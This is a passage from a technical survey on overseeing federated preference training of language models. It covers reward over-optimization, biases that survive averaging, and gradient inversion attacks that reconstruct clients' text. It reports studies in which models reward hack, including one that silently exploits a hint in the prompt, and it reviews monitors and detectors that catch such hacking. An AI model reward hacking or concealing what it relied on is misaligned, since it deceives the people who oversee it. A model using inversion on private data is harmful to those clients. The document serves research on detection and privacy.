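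The DPO loss depends only on how the model treats the two answers in each pair, so it doesn't determine how much probability other answers get. Suppose one client prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and the starting model finds them equally likely. The loss is lowest when the trained model also finds them equally likely. It is the same whether the model gives each a probability of 50%, or gives each 1% and puts the other 98% on an answer C that nobody has rated. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues saw probability shift from the answers in the training data to some that were not in it. Disagreement between clients is normal in a federation, and neither the clients nor the server would have a label for C.

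Over-optimization was worst in small models. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimize almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimization with IPO. Models small enough to fit on a phone are therefore most at risk. Over-optimization could also explain why FedDPO hurt Gemma-2B but not the larger LLaMA-2-7B, although Wu and colleagues attribute the harm to unfamiliar text in the training pairs. Win rates from successive rounds would help distinguish these explanations, since over-optimization should make the win rate rise before it falls.

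### When clients use different reward models

In a real federation, each hospital or company might bring its own reward model. Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *FIRM*. Their clients write answers to their own prompts, score them for helpfulness and harmlessness with two reward models, and train by reinforcement learning. Each client balances the two objectives before it sends its adapter to the server. A penalty keeps the weights on the objectives from fluctuating too much, which would make the clients diverge.

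The main experiments used eight clients, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 16 rounds. In one test, half of the clients replaced their helpfulness reward model with a different public one. The weights on the two objectives and the reward curves stayed close to those from the run in which all clients used the same reward models. Nourzad and colleagues conclude that the method is highly robust to differences between reward models.

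The experiment shows that mixing two reward models did not disrupt training, but it does not show that the answers were equally good. The curves plot proxy scores from reward models of the kind the clients were training to satisfy, so an answer that exploited a flaw in one client's reward model would raise that client's curve. The clients may also have stayed well short of any peak. They trained with a KL target of 0.03, which, if it refers to distance from the starting model, is tiny compared with the values in the worked example.

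A more telling test would take clients that had trained on one of the two helpfulness models and score their answers with both. A widening gap between the two scores would suggest over-optimization. In a real federation, a server could ask clients to run this test on public prompts, if they were willing to run one another's models or reward models.

In another *FIRM* experiment, the conciseness score alone would not have revealed which model had collapsed into very short answers. Nourzad and colleagues added conciseness as a third objective and compared their method with an existing one, which they describe as collapsing in this way. The existing method scored 0.93 on conciseness and 0.50 on helpfulness. Their own method scored higher on both, at 0.99 and 0.65.

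They also printed some answers, including one from the model they had trained to favor helpfulness. When asked whether it is all right to shoot an intruder, the model began "Certainly, you can shoot them" and added cautions afterwards. They had chosen to emphasize helpfulness, so this isn't clearly reward hacking, but a provider would want to know about it. In their impact statement, they acknowledge that biases in the clients' reward models will pass efficiently into the global model.

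### What averaging cancels and what it keeps

Averaging might still undo some of the damage, because the clients' reward models will not all be wrong in the same way. Suppose four equally weighted clients have reward models that add unjustified length bonuses of +0.5, −0.3, +0.1 and −0.3. The mean is zero, so the flaws cancel. But if people everywhere also tend to tap the longer answer, and this adds 0.2 to every client's bonus, the mean becomes 0.2, and adding more clients does not reduce it. This arithmetic is exact for reward models that simply add up features, but only a rough guide for neural networks.

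Averaging dilutes a flaw in just one client, though nothing cancels it. Among 100 equally weighted clients, a bonus of 0.5 at one of them shrinks to 0.005. But clients seldom have equal weight. In the summarization data from Wu and colleagues, one worker made 14% of all the comparisons, and federated averaging would give that worker's habits a 14% weight in any round that included everyone.

The best evidence that averaging helps comes from a centralized method. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models from the same pretrained language model and the same preferences, varying the settings and the order of the data, and then averaged their weights. A language model trained against the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against one unaveraged reward model, according to a separate preference model. Averaging up to ten reward models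 raised the true reward further and delayed its collapse.

Ramé and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging the weights, which weakened the effect of the wrong labels each run had memorized in its own way and preserved what all the runs had learned. An ordinary ensemble, which keeps the models separate and averages their scores, still reproduced the memorized errors. But all the runs also learn any flaw in the data they share. The journalist Roger Montti, summarizing the work, quotes the researchers' acknowledgment that the method does not fully remove "spurious correlations or biases inherent in the preference data".

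FedBis does something similar, since its server averages the clients' selectors before the language model trains on their labels. The clients have different data, which should make their errors more varied than in *WARM*. But they also return to a common model after every round, which leaves them less room to diverge. *WARM* does not show which effect is larger.

The comparison is much weaker for FedRLHF and *FIRM*, where the reward models stay with the clients and the server averages language models trained against them. Each client can therefore exploit its own reward model before any averaging. Averaging may dilute the resulting behavior for the same reason it dilutes a length bonus, but *WARM* did not test this.

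Ensembles have a similar record. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports that they reduced over-optimization in a gold-model experiment like that of Gao and colleagues. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) traced the remaining reward hacking to patterns of error that the ensemble members share. They found that ensembles worked best when their members came from separately pretrained language models. *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews this research, cites a comparison in which ensembles of separate LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of separate output layers on one shared model. Both findings suggest that ensembles work better when their members have less in common.

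Reward models vary most helpfully when they are built on different pretrained models. Federated averaging cannot use this kind of variety, because all the clients must start from the same pretrained model and so inherit its blind spots. FedBiscuit's voting has the same weakness. A server that holds the reward models could add one built on a different language model and look for answers that it rates differently from the rest.

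### No experiment has yet planted a hack and looked for it

To test directly what a server would notice, researchers could give some clients a reward with a known flaw, run the federation, and check whether the server's information reveals the flaw. A search of preprints since 2025 found no such experiment in federated preference learning. It found only centralized work on detection, most of which relies on material that a federated server may lack.

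*RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven public datasets into a benchmark that measures how well language models recognize reward hacking in records of other models' behavior. A language model used as a monitor in this way has to read those records. In FedBis, the server could give the monitor the answers the server generated for DPO training, but in FedRLHF the corresponding text exists only on the clients.

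*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the reward model's internal representations to measure how far each of the trained model's answers lies from the starting model's answers, then calculates the share that are statistical outliers at, say, the 1% level. A rising share signals reward hacking. Under FedRLHF, only the client could do this calculation, but it could send the server the resulting percentage without sending any text.

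*IR$^3$* (2026) requires less. It gives the trained model and a baseline model the same prompts, then infers from their answers what the training rewarded. A federated server has the starting model and the global model, so it could try this with its own prompts. It would recover roughly the average of what the clients rewarded, and only for the kinds of prompts it used.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could use a gold model, as Gao and colleagues did, to label every client's pairs, then add a length bonus to the reward at one client, a tenth of them, or all of them. They could then compare the round in which true reward, as measured by the gold model, began to fall with the first round in which any of the server's checks raised an alarm. If the arithmetic of averaging is a good guide, a bonus at one client would be mostly diluted, while a bonus at every client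 would reach the global model at full strength and no client would stand out to the server.

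## Which biases survive averaging unseen?

Averaging cannot cancel a bias that most raters share, whether it is a social prejudice or a preference for longer responses. Bias also enters federated preference data when some groups take part less often than others, and when people disagree and training favors the larger group's preferences. The source of a bias determines whether a server that sees only averages could notice it.

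### Two models with the same average

Suppose 90 of 100 clients prefer short, direct answers and 10 prefer step-by-step explanations. One model always answers in the majority's style, so it always satisfies the 90 clients and never satisfies the other 10. Another adapts to each client but gives each a bad answer one time in ten. Both models satisfy clients 90% of the time on average, but the first satisfies the majority 100% of the time and the minority 0%, while the second satisfies both groups 90% of the time.

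Preference training pushes towards the first model. If a share *p* of choices favors style A over style B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the two styles rewards that differ by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The model that best balances this reward against the KL penalty then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(A)}{\pi_{ref}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, training to the optimum raises the odds to the tenth power. If the starting model favors neither style, odds of 9 to 1 among the clients become about 3.5 billion to 1 in the model. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves toward it.

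The server could tell the two models apart if it knew how much satisfaction varies between clients. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (Oh and Bui, 2026), a position paper, proposes measuring this by the standard deviation of performance across clients. It is 0.30 for the first model and 0 for the second. The server can calculate it without seeing individual scores if each client submits its score and the square of its score for averaging. The squares average 0.90 for the first model and 0.81 for the second. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.81 for both, leaves variances of 0.09 and 0.

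This works only when each client belongs to one group. If nine in ten patients at each of 100 hospitals want short answers and the rest want explanations, every hospital will report 90% for either model, and the spread will be zero.

### Prejudices that most raters share

Now suppose that at every client, 55% of choices favor answers that assume a doctor is a man. With the same β, the formula turns odds of 55 to 45 into about 7.4 to 1, so 88% of the model's answers contain that assumption. No client stands out, satisfaction is high everywhere, and breaking satisfaction down by group won't help if men and women share the prejudice. To detect the bias, the server needs a standard from outside the federation, such as test prompts that differ only in a person's name.

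A bias can also grow when no rater holds it, if it tends to appear in good answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee demonstrated this for centralized training in *Alignment Tampering* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give two kinds of response to prompts containing "can you": good ones that mentioned "AI" and poor ones that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a preference pair. In 41% of the pairs only the preferred response mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did.

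When two responses had similar content, the judge chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. The reward model still learned to favor the word along with quality, because a preference label records which response won but not why. After reinforcement learning or DPO, the share of responses mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. The win rate against the original model also rose, so anyone monitoring it would have seen only an improvement.

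Choosing the best of 16 responses by reward raised the share of biased responses from 11% to 33% when they were only slightly better than the others, but did not raise it when they were no better. In another test, Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs with this pattern into an ordinary preference dataset. When these pairs made up 5% of the data, they amplified the bias about as much as the original tampered dataset had. Five clients in a hundred could supply that many pairs, although this experiment pooled the data instead of averaging updates.

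Averaging reward models did not protect against the bias. With *WARM*, which keeps any flaw that all the averaged models have learned, the bias rose faster than with the two other robust reward models and reached 100%. The other two limited it to 59% and 67%, but their win rates reached only 64% and 70%, compared with more than 90% for *WARM*.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained the link between the word and quality into their model and leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Milder links seem likely to. If a model happens to write its best answers in American spelling, British users who pick the best answer will also teach it American spelling.

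They also tried to detect the problem by sampling 512 responses to a prompt and checking whether the high-reward and low-reward ones form separate clusters. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one, but they report a false-positive rate of 56% and don't consider the test a practical detector. A FedBis server could try something similar with its own model and selector, but a FedRLHF server does not have the clients' rewards.

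### Groups that take part less often

Fine-tuning a language model takes more computation than a cheap phone can easily supply. *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that devices with few resources may not finish in time, which can bias the model.

Suppose half of all users own old phones, which finish 20% of their rounds, while new phones finish 80%. Old phones then supply only one update in five.

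The server can notice this, because it knows which devices return an update and may know their model and region. Counting each update from an old phone four times would restore the balance if the owners who take part resemble those who don't. The server cannot make this correction for a group it keeps no record of, such as people who find the rating buttons hard to use. They are missing from the average satisfaction score as well as from the training data.

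A small group can also lose influence when it does take part, because differential privacy adds the same amount of noise however few members the group has. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) treats a group's signal as roughly proportional to the square root of its size. By that rule, a group of 100 provides a tenth of the signal of a group of 10,000, so the same noise is ten times as large relative to its signal. Clipping makes this worse when it shrinks some groups' contributions more than others'. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes this uneven clipping as the main cause of the unequal harm.

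Average accuracy can hide a growing disparity between groups. In a federated experiment with classifiers reported in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), adding more noise to protect privacy raised the disparity between groups at the local level from 0.019 to 0.076. Average accuracy was 81.3% without the noise and 81.5% with the most noise.

*Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) found disproportionate harm to some underrepresented groups in image generators, but small groups did not always suffer most. Demelius (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, showed that harm can be unequal on one performance metric but not on another. For language models, *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports that bias in a model's internal probabilities can diverge from bias in the text it writes.

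### Disagreement settled for the majority

When groups have different preferences, larger groups supply more of the training signal. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), a study of centralized training, points out that this puts minorities at a disadvantage even when their preferences are perfectly consistent.

Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, studied an extreme case in which each client had only comparisons about helpfulness or only comparisons about harmlessness. With ten clients and a model of half a billion parameters, they varied the mix of clients and had GPT-4o compare the trained model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The table gives win rates for FedBiscuit and for their own method, FedVPA-GP. The means are calculated from their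 figures.

| Clients with helpfulness data | FedBiscuit, helpfulness | FedBiscuit, harmlessness | FedBiscuit, mean of both | FedVPA-GP, helpfulness | FedVPA-GP, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44.2% | 78.2% | 61.2% | 64.9% | 90.3% |
| 30% | 45.3% | 75.5% | 60.4% | 65.6% | 89.1% |
| 70% | 49.1% | 72.1% | 60.6% | 68.1% | 87.1% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 70.2% | 60.7% | 68.3% | 87.2% |

As the share of helpfulness clients rises from one fifth to four fifths, FedBiscuit gains seven points on helpfulness and loses eight on harmlessness. The mean of the two scores hardly changes, so a server that tracked only the mean would miss the shift.

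FedVPA-GP does better by letting the selector's choices depend on the client. Each client summarizes its preferences as a vector of 32 numbers, which adjusts how the selector chooses between answers. A simple version fails because clients have too little data, and their vectors all end up near the same default. Koo and colleagues therefore use other clients' vectors as a guide and add a penalty that pushes the two kinds of preference apart. The server sorts the vectors into two clusters and later trains a language model that takes a client's vector into account.

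The server can also use the vectors to infer roughly what kind of preferences each client has, without anyone supplying a label. A provider could then test the model separately for each cluster. But if the preferences were political, the vectors would amount to a record of users' politics. The clusters may also be wrong. The method makes them equal in size, so if the server clustered all ten clients and their preferences were split 80/20, at least three of the eight majority clients would be grouped with the minority. The researchers also knew that there were two kinds of preference in their experiment, whereas a real provider would not know how many there were.

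Clients can also adapt a shared model themselves. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* found that one global reward model worked better for clients than several, including when groups differed in size, as long as each client could fine-tune it enough afterwards. As with private adapters, the provider would not see the fine-tuned versions.

*APPA* leaves the model shared and changes how the server combines rewards. Each client stands for a whole group, either a country or an American demographic category. The server's model predicts how a group would answer survey questions, and each group returns a reward between 0 and 1 for how close the prediction comes. The server keeps a running score *h*<sub>g</sub> for each group, made up of 80% of the old score and 20% of the latest average reward. It then computes weights that favor the groups with low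 scores:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}$$

Two groups with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88. The combined reward is the logarithm of the mean of *e*<sup>α<sub>g</sub>*r*<sub>g</sub></sup> over the groups, where α<sub>g</sub> is a group's weight and *r*<sub>g</sub> is its current reward. If the current rewards are also 0.8 and 0.6, a small gain for the lower-scoring group raises the combined reward about eleven times as much as the same gain for the other group. When the groups' rewards are almost equal, the server goes back to a plain average.

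The next table lists the average score across countries, then the worst score of any country, on questions from an international survey.

| Model | Plain average of rewards | Lowest reward only | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |

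Adaptive weights were best for both the average and the worst-off country. The large gap for Qwen3 is probably weak evidence about fairness, because the model seems to have learned nothing in the run with plain averaging. Its average score there was slightly below the 0.730 it had before reinforcement learning. The biggest gain for a worst-off group came when Gemma had to rank the answers, and that group's score rose from 0.359 with plain averaging to 0.461.

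Results were less consistent for American demographic groups. On the ranking task, plain averaging gave Gemma a higher average score than adaptive weights did (0.518 against 0.503), and using only the lowest reward gave Llama's worst-off group a higher score (0.294 against 0.285). Gemma's worst-off group scored 0.315 with adaptive weights, slightly below its 0.318 before reinforcement learning.

The server in *APPA* can correct the imbalance because it receives separate rewards for each group. A religious minority spread across several countries would have no score of its own, so it could fall behind without the server detecting it.

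### How one client's bias reaches the others

Federated training can also spread bias from clients that have it to clients that don't. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, studied this with small classifiers rather than language models. Each of their 51 clients represented a US state or Puerto Rico and trained on census records of 1,000 people. They measured the fairness gap, the largest difference between groups in the chance of a positive prediction among people with the same true outcome.

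On income prediction, the gap between men and women averaged 0.146 for clients that trained alone, 0.177 for a model trained on the pooled data, and 0.198 for the federated model. Accuracy rose from 73.8% for clients training alone to 78.5% with federated training, so anyone checking only accuracy, the usual metric, would have seen a clear success. For health coverage and employment, however, federated training narrowed the gaps by both sex and race, about as much as pooling the data did.

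Chang and Shokri traced the effect by recalculating each round's global model with one client left out and measuring how the gap changed for the other clients. Clients whose own models were most biased tended to widen the gap for others, while the least biased clients narrowed it. The most biased clients got a fairer model than they would have trained alone.

Much of the income model's bias depended on 104 of its 1,792 weights, the ones that directly process a person's sex. Dividing these weights by ten cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. A language model has no single input for sex, so this repair cannot be applied to it directly.

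To repeat the leave-one-out test, a server would need each client's individual update, which secure aggregation hides, and test data labeled by group, which servers seldom have.

### Checking for group bias requires group labels

Comparing results by group requires knowing who belongs to each group. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *AFed* that the usual methods for removing bias assume central access to this information, which makes them impractical in federated learning. A provider of a phone assistant would have to ask users about their ethnicity, religion or health, which may be more sensitive than the prompts it promised not to collect. If it doesn't ask, it may never learn that its model consistently fails the same 10% of users.

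Hospitals are in a better position because they often already record age and sex. They could calculate results for each group themselves and send only totals, although a total for a group of one reveals that person's result. Private measurement methods can reduce this risk, but they still require the group labels to exist somewhere.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to look for such bias. They must examine training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The article specifically mentions cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happens in preference training on a model's own answers.

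These duties do not apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also makes it easier to use group labels. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers and deployers of any AI system may now process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. A federated provider would still have to get the labels from its clients or have them examine the data on its behalf.

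## What does one client's update reveal?

A server that has no prompts, ratings or group labels still receives an update from every participating client. It can study each update before averaging them, unless secure aggregation hides the individual updates in a sum. Researchers have shown that a server can sometimes reconstruct a client's training text from its update, which federated learning is supposed to prevent. An overseer would rather know whether the client's model has begun to exploit its reward, but much less is known about whether an update reveals this.

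### How text leaks from a gradient

A gradient shows how a small change in each of a model's weights would affect the error on the training examples. A toy model might count the words "fever", "cough" and "rash" in a clinical note, multiply each count by a weight and add the results. Its gradient for one note is the counts multiplied by the prediction error. For a note with counts (2, 1, 0) and an error of 0.5, the client sends (1.0, 0.5, 0). The server can tell that the note mentions fever twice as often as cough and never mentions a rash. If the client adds a second note, with counts (0, 1, 3) and an error of −0.2, the sum becomes (1.0, 0.3, −0.6), which many different pairs of notes could produce.

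Gradient inversion is the search for text whose gradient matches the one received. The server knows the model, so it can compute the gradient of any text it guesses. It starts from a random guess *x*′ with label *y*′ and adjusts both to shrink the mismatch with the gradient of the client's real text *x* and label *y*:

$$\|\nabla L(x',y') - \nabla L(x,y)\|^2$$

Recovering a client's data from its gradient worked on images first, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Text consists of tokens (words and fragments of words), and there is nothing halfway between "fever" and "cough". GRAB, the method in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2024), therefore alternates between two searches, one for the tokens and one for their order. It recovered up to 92.9% of the private text from classifiers built on BERT, an older type of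 language model, and remained effective with batches of up to 128 texts. It also worked when the clients froze the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into vectors. If clients train that table, the server can tell which tokens they used, because only the rows for those tokens have a non-zero gradient.

Newer methods use a fact about the layers further in. Each layer multiplies the vector for every token by a weight matrix *W*, and the gradient of that matrix is

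$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} x_i\,\delta_i^{\top}$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the batch, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the vector for token *i*, and δ<sub>i</sub> is the error signal that training passes back to it. Every column of the result is a weighted sum of the token vectors. If the vectors have three dimensions and the text has two tokens, all the columns lie in one plane, and a word whose vector lies outside that plane can't be in the text. With three tokens, the columns can fill the whole space, and then this test can't rule out any words. Real models use vectors with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so in principle the test can rule out words for much longer texts.

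### How much text an observing server can recover

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Gemma-3-4B, a recent Google model, using gradients from next-word prediction, the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning. It scores the recovered texts with ROUGE-1, which measures how many tokens they share with the originals on a scale of 0 to 100. Each text had 16 tokens.

| Texts in the batch | Exact gradients | Gradients with slight noise |
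|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 95.9 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 63.6 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 54.9 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 39.7 |

Mixing several texts protected them more than lengthening a single text did. With the same slight noise, one text of 128 tokens scored 91.2, while eight texts of 16 tokens, the same total, scored 39.7. The method recovers a text from left to right, so each correct token helps it recover the next, but it has to begin each new text without that help.

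*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) focuses on large batches of long texts. Its method shortlists likely tokens, assembles candidate sentences from them, and then picks the small set of sentences whose combined gradients best match the one received. On film reviews of up to 512 tokens and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it scored 89.3 with four reviews in the batch and 76.4 with sixteen. DAGER, an earlier method that tests tokens one by one, dropped from 58.4 to 31.6. SOMP recovered some meaningful text even with 128 reviews. The paper labels these scores ROUGE-L in one place and ROUGE-2 in another, so they can't be compared directly with the scores for Gemma.

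In federated averaging, a client sends the total change in its weights from many training steps, not a single gradient. Li and Li could still recover most of the text from this total in a test on GPT-2 and short film reviews. The recovered text had a ROUGE-1 score of 99.1 when the client made two passes over its data and 95.7 when it made twenty. When training steps are small, the weights barely move, so the total change is close to a sum of gradients at the starting point. Extra passes also repeat the same text. If the client used its extra steps on new text instead, its update would mix more text together, and the results for large batches suggest that this would protect the text better.

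### Adapters leak less to a server that only watches

These experiments used gradients of whole weight matrices, but clients that fine-tune a language model usually send LoRA adapters. The gradient of a rank-*r* adapter matrix has at most *r* independent directions, however large the model is. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) points out that DAGER therefore works on LoRA only if the whole batch has no more tokens than the rank, which is typically between 1 and 64. A rank of 16 would limit the batch to about a dozen English words. In the paper's comparison on 16-token texts, DAGER's results fell steeply once the rank was below 16.

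Suppose a client runs DPO for ten steps, with four preference pairs per step and answers of 200 tokens. Its update mixes 80 answers, or 16,000 tokens, not counting the prompts. With known methods, an observing server would probably recover little from a rank-16 adapter trained this way. This is not guaranteed, because a model has adapters in many layers and each adds some information.

These experiments also covered only classification and next-word prediction, not preference training. If a server did recover both answers in a DPO pair, it could also work out from the update which one the client preferred. Rewards in reinforcement learning are harder to recover. He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to recover situations, actions and rewards from clients that were learning control and driving tasks. They note that different combinations can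 produce the same gradient, and they had to use a small sample of real data to restrict the search to plausible values. The same ambiguity would arise with language models, because one answer with a reward of 2 contributes exactly as much to a policy gradient as two copies of it with a reward of 1 each.

### A server that tampers with the model

All of this assumes that the server follows the protocol and only studies the updates it receives. A dishonest server could instead alter the model it sends to clients so that it can read their text from their gradients. Sami and colleagues demonstrated this for LoRA on several text-classification datasets. With a rank of 4, they recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly. They recovered about 98% to nearly 100% of the tokens from batches of eight texts, and 42% to 52% from batches of 64. The small rank gave no protection because the altered model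 leaked different tokens through different layers.

The altered model is useless for its official task, so a client that tested it before training would detect the change. Few clients do this, because phones train in the background while they charge. The attack also needs only one round. The privacy of an unprotected update therefore depends on the server's honesty as well as on batch size and rank.

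A provider that needs to read examples of prompts and answers, for instance to check for reward hacking, would do better to ask some clients for permission than to reconstruct the text by inverting their updates. Asking would get the exact text. Reconstruction would break the promise under which clients took part, since it is a roundabout way of collecting their text. It would also make for a poor audit, because inversion works best for clients that train on very little text, so the sample would contain the least information about the clients with the most influence on the average.

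### Does reward hacking leave a mark on gradients?

A less intrusive approach would check the gradient for signs of reward hacking without reading the text. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found such signs in centralized training. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but training rewarded only the final answer. In the mathematics problems, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. In one example, the model reached the hinted answer, 6, through plausible steps that never mentioned the hint. Without the hint, it answered 5. The coding tasks had a similar leak. The logic questions had none, but they were multiple choice, so a model could earn the reward with faulty reasoning and a lucky guess.

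To find out which answers were hacks, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. They counted an answer as honest if the model still answered correctly, and as a hack if it failed. For the logic questions, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

The detection method GRIFT computes a separate gradient for each answer, which is the change in weights that would make the model more likely to give that answer to that prompt. To reduce computation, it attaches small LoRA adapters to only the five layers where the model's internal representation changes most, and computes the gradient for these adapters alone. It then multiplies the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. Finally, it scales these numbers to a standard length to produce the answer's "fingerprint".

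A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two groups. Nothing so far tells the groups apart, so an expert reads the 16 answers closest to the center of each group and decides which group is hacking. In the experiments a language model, GPT-5.3, played the expert. Every other answer gets a score based on its squared distances *d*<sub>h</sub> to the hacking center and *d*<sub>c</sub> to the clean one:

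$$S = \frac{e^{-d_h}}{e^{-d_h}+e^{-d_c}}$$

An answer with *d*<sub>h</sub> = 0.2 and *d*<sub>c</sub> = 0.8 scores 0.65, so it probably belongs with the hacks.

Wang and colleagues measured success by F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms. On logical reasoning, GRIFT scored about 80%. TRACE, which cuts the written reasoning short and checks whether the model can already give the right answer, scored about 60%, and a language model that read the full text scored about 40%. On code, the three methods scored about 80%, 60% and 10%, respectively.

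The comparison is a little unfair to the text monitor, which was a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters (32 billion for code), whereas GRIFT used the much newer GPT-5.3 to label its groups. But GPT-5.3 was also easy to fool. At one checkpoint on the coding tasks, it found no hacking in the cleaner group, although only 55% of that group's answers passed the test with the wrong hint. GRIFT tolerates such mistakes because it needs GPT-5.3 only to identify which group is worse.

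GRIFT also fails when nearly all answers are hacks. On mathematics, its F1 fell from 77% early in training to 16% by step 20, when 92% of answers were hacks. The clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size, so it splits such a lopsided set in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues consider this a minor problem because they want to catch hacking early.

Gradient size did not distinguish hacks from honest answers. Early in the mathematics run, it averaged 0.23 for hacks and 0.24 for honest answers, with a spread of more than 0.1 in both. Answer length did not distinguish them either. A server that checked only for unusually large updates would probably miss this kind of hacking.

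### From one answer to a whole update

GRIFT needs a separate gradient for each answer, but a client sends one update for all its answers. In an ideal case where every honest answer had the fingerprint (1, 0) and every hack had (0, 1), a client with 30% hacks would have an average of (0.7, 0.3), and the server could still work out the share of hacks. But real gradients also vary with topic, language and style. A client that asked more medical questions might shift the average just as far, and the server would have no examples to check for the cause.

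Training also weights the answers' gradients before adding them up. DPO subtracts the gradient of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one, so anything the two have in common partly cancels. In GRPO, if all the answers in a group exploit the same flaw and earn the same reward, their weights are all zero because no reward differs from the group's mean. The group then adds only the effect of the KL penalty to the update. A client whose model hacks every time could therefore send an update with hardly any trace of the hacking. GRIFT avoids this problem in centralized training because it computes the gradient of the answer itself, without using the reward.

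When the server generates the answers, as in FedBis, it can run GRIFT itself. It is unknown whether GRIFT would work in that setting, because Wang and colleagues tested it on problems with checkable answers, not on flaws in learned preferences, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Running the detector on the client

In FedDPO and FedRLHF, only the client has the answers, so the client would have to run GRIFT and report, say, the percentage of answers it flagged. Computing power is the first obstacle. Wang and colleagues give an average runtime of 2.82 minutes per answer, or almost four hours for the 80 answers in the DPO example above. A hospital's server could run that overnight, but a phone probably could not.

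Someone also has to read 32 examples and sort them into honest and hacked answers. A hospital could assign a staff member to do this, but a phone's owner could hardly be expected to do it with their own conversations. A language model small enough to run on the phone would be a weaker judge than GPT-5.3, which already missed a lot.

The server would then have to trust, without being able to check, that the client ran the detector unaltered on the same answers it trained on, and that whoever read the examples labeled the two groups correctly. Trusted hardware could prove which program ran, but not that the labels were right. Even an honest report could mislead, because the algorithm always returns two groups, including when no answer is a hack or nearly all of them are. A client with 95% hacks might flag far fewer, so the worst-affected clients could look no worse than average.

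Sending the fingerprints to the server would require less of this trust but bring back the privacy problem. Each fingerprint comes from a single answer, and inversion is easiest with a single text. Compression to 1,024 numbers removes much of the detail, but a server that knew the random matrix could still test for a suspected text by computing its fingerprint and checking for a match.

The server might do better to compute the two centers from public prompts with planted loopholes and send them to the clients. Each client could then measure its distances to these centers, and nobody would have to read private text. It isn't clear that the centers would carry over from public prompts to private ones, or from one round to the next. In the centralized experiments, Wang and colleagues reclustered the answers at each checkpoint.

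The client could also use the result to drop suspicious answers before training on them. Wang and colleagues tested this in centralized training, on a model that had started to exploit the mathematics hints and had a true accuracy of 30.5%. Further training on answers filtered by GRIFT raised that to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% for a random selection of answers. A model that continued training with the loophole and no filter ended at 5.7%, while one trained without the loophole from the start reached 48.4%. The server needs no report for this use, but it cannot tell whether the filter worked.

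### Sorting clients by their updates

A whole update is too coarse for GRIFT, but it is enough to recognize some kinds of training data. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten clients fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA. In the main test, seven clients trained on ordinary chat logs and three, playing attackers, trained on harmful material. A simple pattern test then rated 52% of answers to harmful requests as safe, down from 91%.

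Their detector is a linear probe, about the simplest classifier there is. It takes the change in the adapter's *B* matrices in the model's first layer, scales it to a standard length to give a vector *x*, and calculates the probability that the client's data are harmful:

$$s = \sigma(a^{\top}x + c)$$

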